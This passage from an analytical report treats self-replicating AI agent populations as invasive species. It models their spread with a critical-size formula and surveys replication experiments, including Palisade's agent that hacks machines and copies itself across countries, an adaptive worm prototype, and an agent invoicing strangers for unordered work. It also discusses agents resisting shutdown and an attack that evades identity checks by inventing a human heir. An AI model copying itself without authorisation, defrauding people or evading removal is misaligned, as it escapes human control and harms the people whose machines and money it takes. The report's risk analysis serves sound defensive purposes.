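Wildlife law mostly follows ownership. Wild animals belong to nobody until someone captures them. Domestic animals belong to people who answer for the harm they do. Legislators decide about feral animals case by case, so that the United States protects mustangs as heritage while feral pigs are pests to eradicate, and abandoning an animal is a crime. Hu and Fangting find a counterpart for each of these rules:

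- A law against abandonment would require every agent to have a human owner and a named heir. They wrote a fictional technical standard to this effect, dated 2035.
- A rule of capture would let whoever regains control of an ownerless agent keep it, and people might offer bounties.
- Control of invasive species would become quarantine. Trading sites would delist the agent, and issuers of digital currency would freeze its funds.
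- Some agents would receive protection because people had grown fond of them.

Hu and Fangting then look for ways around their own standard. In their most effective attack, an agent hires people to pass identity checks for it, invents a human heir and uses that heir to inherit itself. The same attack would threaten Ball's identifiers, which also depend on telling humans from agents.

They claim that eradication is impossible on a blockchain. This is too strong, and one of their own examples counts against it. In 2016, after a bitter dispute, users of the Ethereum blockchain stopped a rogue program by changing the rules of the whole network. Even if the contract that pays for an agent's language model is on the blockchain, the model also has to run on somebody's computer, and the owner can unplug it.

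*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes much the same situation without comparing agents to animals. An organisation believes it has retired its agents, but some instances keep running as a "shadow population" that nobody oversees. In this account, the agents' actions are still attributable to the organisation that first deployed them. Under Hu and Fangting's comparison, nobody is responsible for the harm feral agents do and the public bears it, so a company with a shadow population would presumably prefer that description.

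Neither version adds much to Cases B and C. The hosted agents in Case B have a provider and an operator, both of which still exist and are easy to find. In Case C, each bank is responsible for its own copy, as a dog owner is for a dog. That settles who pays if one copy causes harm, but it doesn't help thousands of banks give up their copies together.

### Agents that can change the model underneath

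An agent may also be able to spread without copying its weights. *Personality Self-Replicators*, a forum post from early 2026, explains how this could work with OpenClaw, a free program that lets a language model operate a computer. OpenClaw agents differ from one another only in a few text files, about 50 kilobytes in total. These files hold an agent's instructions, personality and memories. A company usually supplies the model remotely, and anyone can download the program.

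In the post's example, a user tells an agent to copy itself to a cloud host and goes to bed. The agent uses her credentials to rent a server, downloads OpenClaw, copies its files across and starts the program. There are now two agents with the same personality and mostly the same aims. Even a megabyte of these files takes about a second to upload over a slow home connection. At that speed, the terabyte of weights a large model might need would take more than nine days.

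The files can also direct a different model. One of the popular posts Clark saw on Moltbook was about how it feels to switch from Anthropic's Claude to Kimi, a Chinese open-weight model. Such agents make it harder to say what "the AI system" is, which is assumed to be clear in the standard scenarios. A commenter on *Personality Self-Replicators* lists several things that could each try to replicate: the weights, a character, a single conversation, or the whole assembly of model, tools and memory. Deleting one set of weights would leave the character's files intact, so the population could continue on another model, though the agents might behave somewhat differently.

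Besides shutdowns by hosts and model providers, the post considers blocking the agents' funds and exploiting security flaws in the program that runs them. But somebody has to notice the agents first, and an agent that sends requests to a model looks like many other web applications. The author expected scams, spam and wasted computing power, with damage comparable to that from computer viruses, and thought the few companies with good enough models would at first have great power to stop the spread. That power is shrinking. *The Next Ecology*, a forum post written after the July incident, describes the open-weight model Kimi 3 as capable enough to be a threat and its running cost as the remaining obstacle.

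The ability to change models affects Case B most, because agents whose files are stored elsewhere could continue on another company's model. In Case A, the agents could keep running after any particular open-weight model was withdrawn. Ball's identifiers would also fail to track them if the identifiers were assigned to model families. In Case C, however, the ability to change models is useful, because a bank whose agents can run on a competing model can drop a faulty model without giving up agents altogether.

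### What invasion biology predicts

The comparison with invasive species predates today's agents. The World Economic Forum's *AI weeds* (2018) describes a scenario in which people gradually give useful programs the ability to hide from antivirus software, copy themselves, move between machines and rewrite their own code. Nobody intends any harm, but the programs vary and multiply until they clog the internet. According to the article, people would probably control them no better than they control invasive plants in their gardens.

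Biologists have a fair amount of evidence about invading plants. In 2002, Marcel Rejmánek and Michael Pitcairn reviewed campaigns against exotic weeds in California. Professionals usually eradicated infestations smaller than one hectare, but only about a third of those between 1 and 100 hectares and a quarter of those between 101 and 1,000. Costs rose steeply with the size of the infestation.

The spread of the seaweed *Caulerpa taxifolia* shows how delay can make a species harder to remove. In 1984 it covered about a square metre of seabed below Monaco's oceanographic museum. Nobody removed it, and it spread along the coasts of several Mediterranean countries. When divers found the same seaweed in a Californian lagoon in 2000, a team started killing it within weeks, and the authorities declared it gone in 2006, at a cost of about $7 million.

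When eradication fails, people usually settle for permanent suppression. The United States and Canada have poisoned the larvae of the sea lamprey, a parasitic fish, in rivers around the Great Lakes since the 1950s. This has cut lamprey numbers by roughly 90%, but they recovered when the pandemic interrupted the treatment. Similarly, police from eight countries seized the servers of Emotet, a malicious program, in 2021, but according to *Personality Self-Replicators*, it was spreading again within a year.

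A small population is easier to remove because searchers can check every place it occupies and are less likely to miss a survivor. It may also shrink on its own. In *Ecology of AI Agents*, Crawley and Tanaka (2026) find in a deliberately simple mathematical model that if agents cooperate to gain access to computers, a group below a certain size can shrink while a larger one grows.

Late eradication is rare but possible. Vaccines helped eradicate smallpox and rinderpest, a cattle disease that disappeared by 2011, although Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) calls smallpox the only infectious disease that humans have eradicated. In 2018 conservationists declared the island of South Georgia free of rats, which had lived there for about two centuries. The sea kept new rats from replacing the dead ones. Case A has no obvious equivalent of a vaccine or a surrounding sea.

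If the comparison holds, acting in the first weeks of Case A would cost far less than acting later, and a government that misses them should budget for permanent control. Case B is more like an island with a single owner, who can clear it even at a late stage if nothing has left it. For Case C, a crop would be a better comparison than a weed. Nobody could eradicate wheat, because people depend on it and keep planting it, not because it is hard to find.

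### Where the comparison breaks down

Unlike weeds, which get their sunlight free, agents need computing power, and Ball regards this running cost as the only limit on replication that is built into the technology. *The Next Ecology* estimates that the hardware for a leading model costs around a million dollars. Smaller models cost far less. Qu and colleagues mention one that its maker says can run for about a dollar an hour, or $168 for a full week. They also mention an agent that earned around $200 in one week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts. An agent with those costs and earnings could just about support itself, but Ball expects competition among agents to push the pay for such work down to subsistence level. Lower pay would slow the spread of agents that pay for their own computing more than the spread of those that run on other people's electricity. It would also do little to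 limit dormant copies, since storing 50 kilobytes costs almost nothing.

People and agents can redesign AI systems deliberately, whereas plants depend on random mutation. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research press release about a paper by Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry, stresses that AI systems could also inherit what their predecessors learned. It warns that imperfect control favours traits that help a system escape it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. A slow response may therefore do even more harm than it does with weeds. However, Qu and colleagues observe that agents that modify themselves often break things that worked before. Defenders can also redesign their tools.

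A single software update can protect millions of machines within days, while someone fighting a weed has to treat every field. If the agents in Case A all enter through the same security flaw, a fix could close that route almost everywhere, though some owners will never install it. Updates may also help the agents. *Personality Self-Replicators* notes that developers quickly patch the programs that agents run on, which closes flaws defenders might have used to stop them.

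Invasive species sometimes have human helpers, such as gardeners who plant them and protesters who oppose a cull. Unlike these species, an AI agent can recruit its own helpers by hiring people, asking for donations or persuading somebody that it deserves to survive. If even one person is willing to restart the agent from a stored copy, removing every running copy does not eradicate it.

### Whether a spreading population needs aims

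Boudry objects in *What Does AI Want?* that describing AI systems in terms of species and survival may attribute aims to software that merely follows instructions. Evolved creatures have drives that persist across situations and serve self-preservation, whereas a program's "goal" is a narrow target that somebody gave it, and a language model does nothing until someone prompts it. Boudry thinks even "deception" is the wrong word for what models do. A moth isn't conscious of its deceptive markings either, but the spread of its genes depends on whether they fool predators, and nothing comparable depends on whether a deployed model fools its user.

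The usual reply is that a population can grow without aims. *Personality Self-Replicators* compares agents to chain letters, which spread whether or not their contents are true. Qu and colleagues assume that agents always follow instructions, and their scenario requires only an instruction to keep earning and copying. Boudry accepts much of this and supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. He notes that a virus causes havoc without wanting to kill anyone. *The Selfish Machine*, an earlier paper by Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich, also grants that superintelligent AI could gravely endanger human societies if it reproduced without human supervision.

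Case A seems to meet Boudry's own test for a real evolutionary process, because how many copies a system leaves depends on how well it hides from people. In Case C the banks and the developer decide which systems to keep, which is much closer to dog breeding. The objection weakens predictions about what a spreading population would do, such as seek to dominate people, more than predictions about how hard it would be to remove. Boudry adds that computer worms have been loose since the 1980s without taking over the internet. That is roughly what long-term suppression looks like, though those worms could not develop new ways to break into computers.

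The remaining disagreement is mostly about how far AI is from that point. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without authorisation. They also worry about AI that people still breed, because developers can judge complex systems only by their outward behaviour and may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry answers that dog breeders knew nothing about genes for thousands of years and did well enough. But dog breeders were not selecting for intelligence, which the three researchers expect to make AI systems better at escaping control. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, ask for measurable criteria to tell when a deployed system has become able to evolve. Regulators could apply such criteria without first settling whether the system has goals or what they are.

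## When a population of AI systems outlasts removal

Whether a species persists in a new place depends on how fast it multiplies and how fast it dies off. The same comparison gives measurable criteria for AI agents. Qu and colleagues propose two: an agent without a sponsor must earn at least what it costs to run, and new copies must appear faster than people take copies down. Crawley and Tanaka break the second criterion into its component quantities, and in their model the outcome can depend on the starting number of agents.

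### Earning enough to keep running

The first condition is

E[R] ≥ C(inference) + C(tools) + C(cloud) + C(transactions) + C(retries)

E[R] is an agent's expected revenue over some period, such as a week. The costs on the right, over the same period, are for running the model, outside tools, server and storage rental, payment fees, and work wasted on failed attempts.

The Remote Labor Index, a test built from 240 real freelance projects, allows a rough estimate of what an AI agent could earn. The projects were worth $144,000 in total according to The Decoder, an average of $600 each. Human judges decide whether an AI system's work is at least as good as the paid professional's. If an agent charges the human price for such projects and is paid only when its work passes, its expected revenue per attempt is its success rate times $600. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital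 Labor Automation* gives three models' success rates and the caps on what each could spend per project. Hinchcliffe (2026), in *The Looming Labor Cliff*, quotes a rate of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 from Anthropic's own comparisons.

| Model | Success rate | Expected revenue per attempt | Spending cap per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $38 | $50 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $50 | $50 |
| Fable 5 | 15.8% | $95 | $150 |
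| Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | $248 | $150, if the same as for Fable 5 |

An agent that spends $150 per attempt breaks even at a success rate of 25%, which Fable 5 missed and Fable 5.2 clearly passed. The caps are upper limits, so the earlier models may have done somewhat better than the table suggests. But the projects a model completes may also be the cheaper ones. Some buyers are also more demanding than the index's judges. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested on tasks from the research group Epoch AI met the standard the group expects of its employees.

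The calculation also assumes that someone gives the agent a steady supply of paid work. Agents do far worse when they have to find customers themselves. In the newest such test, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three leading models ran real businesses without human help. Each model started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all 15 had lost money by the end. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first, with an average loss of $89 and no sales. A business called Santa Picked Up made four sales but lost $177.

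Trials longer than three days have not gone much better. A Stockholm café managed by a Gemini agent took in $5,700 in roughly its first month and spent over $16,000, some of it on setup (Landymore, 2026, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*). In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) ran six agents for about twelve weeks, aiming for them to earn enough to keep running. None did before a starting balance of $600 ran out, so the researchers began paying an allowance of $15 a day. The first money an agent earned on its own was $5, on day 85, when a stranger bought its book of essays. Masumori and colleagues attribute the low earnings partly to online phone checks and sign-up forms designed for human users, and partly to the agents being much better at solving problems people give them than at finding problems worth solving.

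Inference's share of total costs varies a lot. Running GPT-6 Astra as an engineer costs under $6 an hour, or about $1,000 for a week without breaks, according to Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). In *CoffeeBench* (2026), a simulated coffee trade in which six agents each run a firm with $7,000 in cash, model fees for all six totaled $124 over ninety simulated days. In *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), five agents managed simulated vending machines. Four earned less than a simple rule-based program, and the agents ranked differently by return per dollar of inference than by return alone.

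Agents can also sell services to other agents, but that market is tiny so far. AgentMarketIndex's *Where AI agent services actually make money* counts 97,660 services in use. Their calls over 30 days were worth $87,487 at list price, or about 90 cents per service, though the amount actually paid may differ.

Most of these trials measure earnings that are honest, or at least supervised. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models spent about $2,800 on inference and $360 on purchases in 72 hours and had no revenue. One of them, Qwen 3.8, invoiced strangers a total of $12,350 for work they had never ordered, but the experimenters cancelled the invoices. If the strangers had paid a quarter of the total, that would have roughly covered the costs of all seven models. Qu and colleagues expect some agents to drift towards such methods if those methods pay better than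 legal work.

Agents that must find honest customers currently mostly fail the first condition, though a model that can do 41% of freelance projects to a professional standard is probably not far from meeting it in some line of work. Qu and colleagues point out that an agent does not need to be profitable at everything, or all the time. The condition does not apply to agents running on hijacked machines.

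### Copying faster than people remove copies

The second condition is

λ(spawn) > λ(takedown)

Here λ(spawn) is the number of new working copies that appear per day, and λ(takedown) is the number that people remove per day.

For agents that pay their own running costs, the first condition limits how easily they can meet the second, because a new copy costs money before it earns any. An agent that earns $200 a week and costs $168 to run has $32 left. If starting a copy requires paying a week's costs in advance, the agent can afford a new one about every five weeks. The population would then shrink if hosts shut down more than 19% of the copies each week.

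Because the condition concerns averages, a small population can die out by chance even when the condition holds. Suppose each copy has a 10% chance per day of producing another and a 5% chance of being removed, independently of the rest. By a standard result on births and deaths, a population that starts from one copy eventually dies out with probability 5/10, or one half. If it starts from ten copies, the probability is one half to the tenth power, or about 0.1%.

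Qu and colleagues claim that outside control cannot stop self-sovereign agents from existing. That is hard to reconcile with this condition, because a population that loses copies faster than it gains them eventually disappears. The claim is more plausible if people keep releasing new agents. If each week removal cuts a population by 20% and people release ten new agents, the population settles at 50, even though no agent replaces itself.

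Cadotte (2026) proves a stronger version of this in *Evolutionary AI Control*. A company might allow a coding agent to copy itself for large tasks, and a small fraction of the copies might start copying themselves outside the permitted environment. Monitoring may remove these so fast that each leaves fewer than one successor on average, so every unauthorised line dies out. The expected number of unauthorised copies can still grow without limit if the authorised population keeps expanding and producing new ones.

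### The model without collaboration

Crawley and Tanaka use "population" in the same sense as Case A does, and they count a controller and its subagents as one member if they act as a single system. The model uses these quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| N | Number of active agents in the population |
| τ | Average length of one attempt to add agents |
| μ | Fraction of the population that disappears during one interval of length τ |
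| κ | Number of agents that a success adds, per agent taking part |
| q | Chance that an agent working alone succeeds |
| p(N) | Chance that N agents working together succeed |

If the agents work independently, N agents make N attempts in each interval. On average qN of these succeed, and each success adds κ agents, so the population gains κqN. It loses μN over the same interval. The rate of change, dN/dt, therefore satisfies

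τ · dN/dt = N(κq − μ)

The population grows if κq is greater than μ, so each agent's chance of success, q, must exceed μ/κ. This is Qu and colleagues' second condition in more detail, with the spawn rate per agent equal to κq/τ and the takedown rate equal to μ/τ. The population's size, N, doesn't affect its percentage growth rate, because doubling N doubles both gains and losses.

### How collaboration creates a critical size

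Suppose instead that all the agents work on one shared attempt, perhaps a way into a widely used cloud service. If it succeeds, every member can use the opening to set up copies, so the population gains κN agents at once. The equation becomes

τ · dN/dt = N(κ · p(N) − μ)

The threshold probability is still μ/κ, but the chance of success now depends on N. Crawley and Tanaka work out how by treating the attempt as a search. Adding an agent takes a sequence of steps, such as finding a weak machine, getting in, installing the software and checking that it works. Each step offers several options, most of which lead nowhere. If every option opens B more, searching one step deeper takes about B times as much work, so the depth agents can reach grows only with the logarithm of the work they do.

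They also assume that going slightly deeper always resolves the same fraction of the cases that are still unsolved, at a rate ρ. The chance of failure then shrinks exponentially with depth, and therefore as a power of the work. If N agents do N times as much useful work as one, the result is

p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₁) · N^(−β)

where p₁ is the chance that a single agent succeeds and β = ρ / ln B. Crawley and Tanaka call β the collaboration gain. Doubling the population multiplies the chance of failure by 2^(−β), so a larger β means that extra agents help more.

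The critical size is the N at which p(N) equals μ/κ. Solving for it gives

N(critical) = ((1 − p₁) / (1 − μ/κ))^(1/β)

A population below the critical size shrinks, and one above it grows, even though its individual agents are no more capable. If μ is at least as large as κ, there is no critical size, because losses equal or exceed gains even when every attempt succeeds.

Ecologists call such a threshold a strong Allee effect, after Warder Clyde Allee, who found with a colleague in 1932 that goldfish survive longer in a group than alone. In a weak Allee effect, individuals also do better in larger groups, but a small population can still grow.

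### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative, not measured. Let κ = 0.5, so a successful attempt by 100 agents adds 50 more. Let μ = 0.1, so a tenth of the agents disappear in each interval. Suppose a single agent succeeds 5% of the time and β = 0.05, which gives p(N) = 1 − 0.95 · N^(−0.05).

The threshold probability is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, and the critical size is (0.95/0.8)^20, or about 31. If defenders raise losses from 10% to 15% per interval, the threshold probability rises to 0.3 and the critical size to (0.95/0.7)^20, or about 450.

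| Agents | Chance of success | Expected change per interval, μ = 0.1 | Expected change per interval, μ = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | −7.5% | −12.5% |
| 10 | 15% | −2.3% | −7.3% |
| 31 | 20% | 0 | −5% |
| 100 | 25% | +2.3% | −2.7% |
| 450 | 30% | +5% | 0 |
| 1,000 | 33% | +6.4% | +1.4% |

Removing 50% more agents therefore makes the critical size more than fourteen times larger. At 20% losses, the critical size would be about 9,800. If the model is roughly right, modest improvements in finding and closing copies would help a great deal.

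A critical size would also make removal easier because not every agent would have to be removed. When agents instead multiply independently and each succeeds often enough, a few survivors can rebuild the population. In the example with μ = 0.1, reducing 100 agents to 20 is enough, because the remaining 20 then tend to dwindle under the usual removals alone. Splitting 100 agents into ten groups of ten that can't contact one another has a similar effect, because each group shrinks. Conversely, two declining groups of 20 could merge and start to grow. Cadotte gives a related example in which two lines of agents decline when separate but grow when together, because each raises the other's rate of reproduction.

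### What tests on small groups can miss

A laboratory that finds a few agents can't sustain themselves has learned little about whether a few thousand could. In Crawley and Tanaka's illustration, the largest group tested has 16 agents and would shrink, while any group above about 463 would grow. The gap is wider in practice. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, a mathematical question about fluids, but its published results for groups of agents on cybersecurity tasks stop at 16.

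Crawley and Tanaka propose ecological red teaming and population pacing. Red teaming means deliberately trying to provoke dangerous behaviour in a test. Ecological red teaming would examine whether a population of agents can grow. It would measure how the population's chance of successfully hacking or copying itself changes with its size, how many agents the captured computers could support, and how fast people shut down unauthorised agents. In population pacing, a developer gradually increases the number of agents in a controlled environment, estimates the critical size along the way and keeps its deployments below that size. A more capable model has a lower critical size, so the developer would have to repeat the estimate for each generation.

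Extrapolating from small groups is risky because the formula uses 1/β as an exponent. The only public data Crawley and Tanaka found on how groups of agents do at hacking come from tests in which teams of 1, 4 and 16 agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried to exploit known software flaws. They fitted a curve for each of five levels of reasoning effort and got values of β between 0.025 and 0.069. Within that range, the critical size in the worked example could be from 12 to about 970 when μ = 0.1, and from 84 to about 200,000 when μ = 0.15. Each curve is fitted to only three data points, and exploiting a known flaw is only part of setting up a new agent. Crawley and Tanaka treat the fits as a consistency check and do not claim that any current population is near a threshold.

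Pacing would therefore require tests close to the size of the planned deployment, which are expensive. Even then, a laboratory can measure p(N) much better than μ, because μ depends on how quickly cloud hosts, companies and the police would react in the real world.

### Testing the assumptions

The model assumes that the fraction of agents lost is the same at every population size. But a larger population is probably easier to notice, which could prevent takeoff. In the worked example, a tenfold increase in size raises expected gains by about four or five percentage points. If losses start at 10% for a single agent and rise by six percentage points with each tenfold increase, the population never grows.

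The share of agents removed may instead fall as the population grows, because defenders have limited staff. Suppose independent agents add 5% to their number in each interval, while a response team can remove at most 50. The team can eventually eliminate any population below 1,000, but a larger one will keep growing. The population therefore has a critical size even though the agents don't collaborate.

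Even the order in which defenders use their measures can matter. Cadotte shows that alternating between two sets of controls can make a population double every generation, even though either set alone would wipe it out. For example, one measure might delete agents on home computers and drive agents off rented servers, with each agent driven off leaving two copies on home computers. A second measure does the reverse. Either measure would eliminate the population within two rounds if defenders kept using it, but if they alternate, starting with the first, a population that starts on rented servers doubles every round.

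Treating κ as constant assumes that computers, credentials and other systems to recruit never run short, which can hold only for a while. If only 10,000 machines are within reach in the worked example, and κ falls in proportion to the share already occupied, the critical size hardly changes but growth stops at around 4,700 agents. Scarcity therefore limits how large the population becomes more than whether it takes off. κ may fall much sooner for agents that rent their machines, because they also compete for customers.

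The mix of agents also has to stay the same, which seems the least realistic assumption for a population that people are trying to remove. For example, a population might start with 100 independent agents, all of which add 10% per interval. Ninety are easy to find and lose 20% per interval, while the other ten are harder to find and lose 5%. The total falls to about 37 after 19 intervals, and the defenders might reasonably think they are winning. By then most of the survivors are hard to find, and after 48 intervals there are more than 100 agents again, even though no agent has changed. Cadotte proves a similar result about limits on unauthorised copying, showing that a population can exceed a certified average while every type in it behaves exactly as it did when evaluators tested it.

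Finally, the model assumes that all the agents make a single shared attempt and never duplicate one another's work. Crawley and Tanaka relax the assumption of no duplication in an appendix, again starting from 16 tested agents and a critical size of 463. If each added agent contributes somewhat less than the one before, the critical size rises to about 1,700. If a shared bottleneck limits the total work, the critical size is about 550, but with a slightly smaller collaboration gain, no population of any size grows. If coordination eventually hinders the work, the population grows only between about 760 and 2,610 agents. They add that a population able to split into independent groups would avoid this upper limit.

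A single shared attempt also makes growth very uneven, which the equation doesn't show because it follows the average. At the critical size of 31, one attempt in five succeeds. A success leaves the population 40% larger after losses, and a failure leaves it 10% smaller. One success and four failures multiply the population by 1.4 × 0.9⁴, or about 0.92, so it shrinks in a typical run, while a few lucky runs keep the average level. The population in a typical run starts to grow only at around 83 agents. Takeoff therefore becomes a serious possibility at the critical size, but not a certainty.

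### Which of the three cases the model describes

Case A, in which copies of an open-weight agent run on machines in many countries, fits best. The agents add members by renting or hijacking machines and lose them as owners and hosts notice. The population can have a critical size only if the agents cooperate. If they don't, the simpler equation applies and only each agent's own chance of success matters. A single μ averages over hosts and countries that may respond very differently. And since the model counts only active agents, N can fall to zero while dormant copies remain. Population pacing offers little help, because nobody decides how many copies of an open-weight agent people start.

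In Case B, where a group of hosted agents acts outside its permissions, the model describes the period before the provider notices. The agents may start further instances or recruit agents that are already running, which Crawley and Tanaka count as additions. While nobody is looking for them, μ is small and the critical size is low. Once the provider refuses their requests, μ rises to nearly 1, far above any plausible κ. No population is then large enough to survive unless its agents pass for ordinary customers or switch to another company's model. Pacing suits this case much better because the developer or provider can limit how many agents run at once.

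Case C falls outside the model. The system that thousands of banks license does not try to add copies of itself, so p(N), the chance of success, does not apply. The number of copies rises when banks license the system and falls when they give it up. Setting μ close to zero would describe the result but not explain it, because the model takes μ as given. μ stays low because the banks depend on the system, and better detection would not change that.

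## Adaptation and resistance in replication experiments

How fast a population of agents grows depends on how often copying attempts succeed and how quickly people remove the copies. Since late 2024, several research groups have measured the success rate of copying in laboratories. Accounts of the results often describe the agents as adapting to obstacles or resisting shutdown. Each description covers several different behaviors, which call for different countermeasures.

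### Kinds of adaptation and kinds of resistance

An agent can adapt by changing its plan. For example, if a program won't install, the agent reads the error message and tries another version. Its weights stay the same, so unless it writes down what it learned, it loses that information when the task ends.

A lineage of copies can adapt even if no single copy does. If copies differ, pass on their differences and survive removal at different rates, selection increases the hardier copies' share of the population.

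People can also repair or improve a system. For example, a developer might train a better model, or a criminal running a swarm of agents might fix whatever got half of them caught. Deleting copies doesn't stop this kind of adaptation, because people still know how to make the changes.

An AI system resists deliberately if it acts to prevent a shutdown because it has detected that one is coming. Agent-4 does this in the escape scenario, and the standard scenarios describe no other kind of resistance. But an agent can also be hard to stop as a by-product of its task. An agent told to keep a website running may restart a server that an administrator has switched off, just as it would after a power cut. People can also defend a system by paying its bills, restarting it or fighting an order to switch it off.

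One way to tell whether an agent resists shutdown deliberately or as a by-product of pursuing its task is to state in its instructions that people may stop it at any time. The agent looking after the website should then leave the server off. An agent set on avoiding shutdown would keep resisting, perhaps more discreetly. The two cases can overlap, since an agent might deliberately avoid shutdown to finish its task.

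### Copying onto a machine that is already open

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published RepliBench, an early systematic test of replication, in 2025. It divides replication into separate tasks in four areas: obtaining resources, copying weights out of a developer's systems, installing them on other computers, and keeping access to those computers. AISI tested seven leading models, and none could do every part. They were good at dealing with cloud hosts but struggled to set up copies and keep access to the machines, both of which persistence depends on. AISI cautioned that a model able to do all the parts separately might still fail to combine them.

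Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai tested the whole sequence from the point where the agent already had access to the second machine. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), they reported that two systems had copied themselves. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, extended the test to 32 open-weight models. Each model got a general-purpose program for issuing commands and was told to replicate, but not how. It had ten attempts, and an attempt succeeded if a separate copy of both the model and its program was running and answered requests.

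Eleven of the 32 succeeded at least once. The success rate rose with model size, from 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) to 70% for one with 123 billion. A model with 14 billion parameters can run on a personal computer.

OpenAI and Google had given their own models the lowest risk rating for self-replication. Pan and colleagues used weaker models and got a more alarming result, partly because the companies had scored component tasks. The companies also published little about the programs they built around their models, and such programs can greatly affect what a model achieves.

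The Fudan copies could run without the original, but they ran on the researchers' own hardware, and the researchers reset everything before each new attempt. The experiment therefore shows that many models could install themselves on a machine by early 2025, but not that any could find one where they could keep running.

### Breaking in first

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, a Palisade Research study, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) required the agent to break into the second machine before copying anything. They named the target in the prompt and told the agent to get in, obtain login details and set up a working copy there. Each target ran a web application that the researchers had built with one easy security flaw and no defences. The agent had to find the flaw itself and work out how to use it.

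The Qwen models copied their own weights. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models can't access their own, so the researchers had them install a copy of Qwen instead. The well-known 81% figure for Claude Opus 4.6 therefore measures how well Claude sets up another company's model.

| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate without refusals | Success rate in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
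| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |

Air and colleagues emphasize the rates that exclude refusals, which makes sense for estimating what a determined attacker could do. Attackers can reword the request, or remove refusals from an open-weight model altogether through further training. The rates for all runs are more relevant to agents that nobody has prepared in this way.

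The researchers also tested whether copies could make further copies. They saved the state of a successful copy, started it up as the new attacker and gave it a target with a different flaw. Again excluding refusals, the larger Qwen model succeeded in 9% of attempts at the second step and 6% at the third. It refused in 327 of 421 runs at the third step. A copy inherits its original's training, including any tendency to refuse, so a chain of copies can end without anyone intervening.

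In one test, the researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B a single prompt on a machine in Canada. The model broke into a machine in the United States, installed a copy of itself and passed on the prompt. That copy did the same to a machine in Finland, and the next copy did the same to one in India. The whole sequence took 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help. The researchers had arranged for the target's name in the prompt to lead each copy to the next machine, so no copy had to search for a target.

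This chain shows what is possible more than what is typical. If each step succeeded about one time in three, as that model's attempts on the first target did, about one chain in 27 would complete all three steps without a retry. Each finished copy could keep running as long as someone paid for its machine, which costs one or two dollars an hour to rent. Nobody tried to remove the copies before the researchers ended the experiment, when the last copy was still working.

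### Running on captured machines

Every copy in the Palisade experiment needed a server with at least one expensive graphics processor, the type of chip that runs large models. Few machines connected to the internet have such a processor. A team from the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute, the University of Cambridge and the software company ServiceNow built a prototype that partly avoids this requirement, described in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026). When the prototype captures a machine with a graphics processor, it installs the model there. When it captures a weaker machine, such as a camera, it installs only a small program that sends requests to a captured machine running the model.

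In each of 15 runs, the researchers released the prototype on an isolated network of 33 machines and left it alone for seven days. They had given every machine weaknesses common in company networks. On average, the prototype took control of 23 machines and copied itself to 20. It produced about five generations of copies on average and seven at most.

In *Import AI 467*, Clark multiplies the success rates of the stages (about 80% for finding a weakness, 53% for exploiting it and 88% for copying) and gets roughly 37% for a complete attack. Yet the prototype reached 62% of the network, probably because copies kept retrying machines where others had failed. The success rate of one attempt can therefore understate how far a population of copies will spread if nobody interrupts it.

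The researchers contributed more here than in the earlier studies. They supplied ready-made tools for each stage, including copying, and a detailed scheme that broke the model's reasoning into small steps. They also built in limits on the prototype's spread and gave it no means of hiding.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to self-sustaining copies, because the captured machines do all the computing and the attacker pays nothing for additional ones. But the cameras and other weak devices depend on the machines that run the model, and removing those machines would leave the rest without instructions. No one tried to remove them while the experiment measured spread.

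The prototype also spread slowly. Guan and colleagues report that it took about five days to reach half of the network. It grew from one machine to about 16 in that time, doubling roughly every 30 hours, whereas the WannaCry worm of 2017 hit hundreds of thousands of systems within days. The prototype has to query its model hundreds of times before each attack, a delay the researchers expect faster hardware and better models to shorten.

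Zhou and Freeman (2026), two members of Anthropic's security testing team, have since examined much cheaper hardware. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, they conclude that small models may be months away from replicating across household devices such as smart ovens and off-brand television boxes. Their evidence comes from several separate tests, none of which shows a small model completing the whole replication process.

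In one test, the researchers themselves spread a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 television boxes that cost $55 each. According to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a detailed Chinese-language account of the work, the boxes together produced 0.39 tokens, or fragments of words, per second. At that speed, a page of text takes about half an hour to produce. The same account mentions Kimwolf, a criminal network that controlled more than 2 million hijacked devices at its peak, many of them similar boxes. In groups of 15, that many devices could run about 133,000 copies of the model.

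Another test measured whether a model could get a second model running on unfamiliar hardware. A model with 9 billion parameters managed this on 8 of 9 types of machine.

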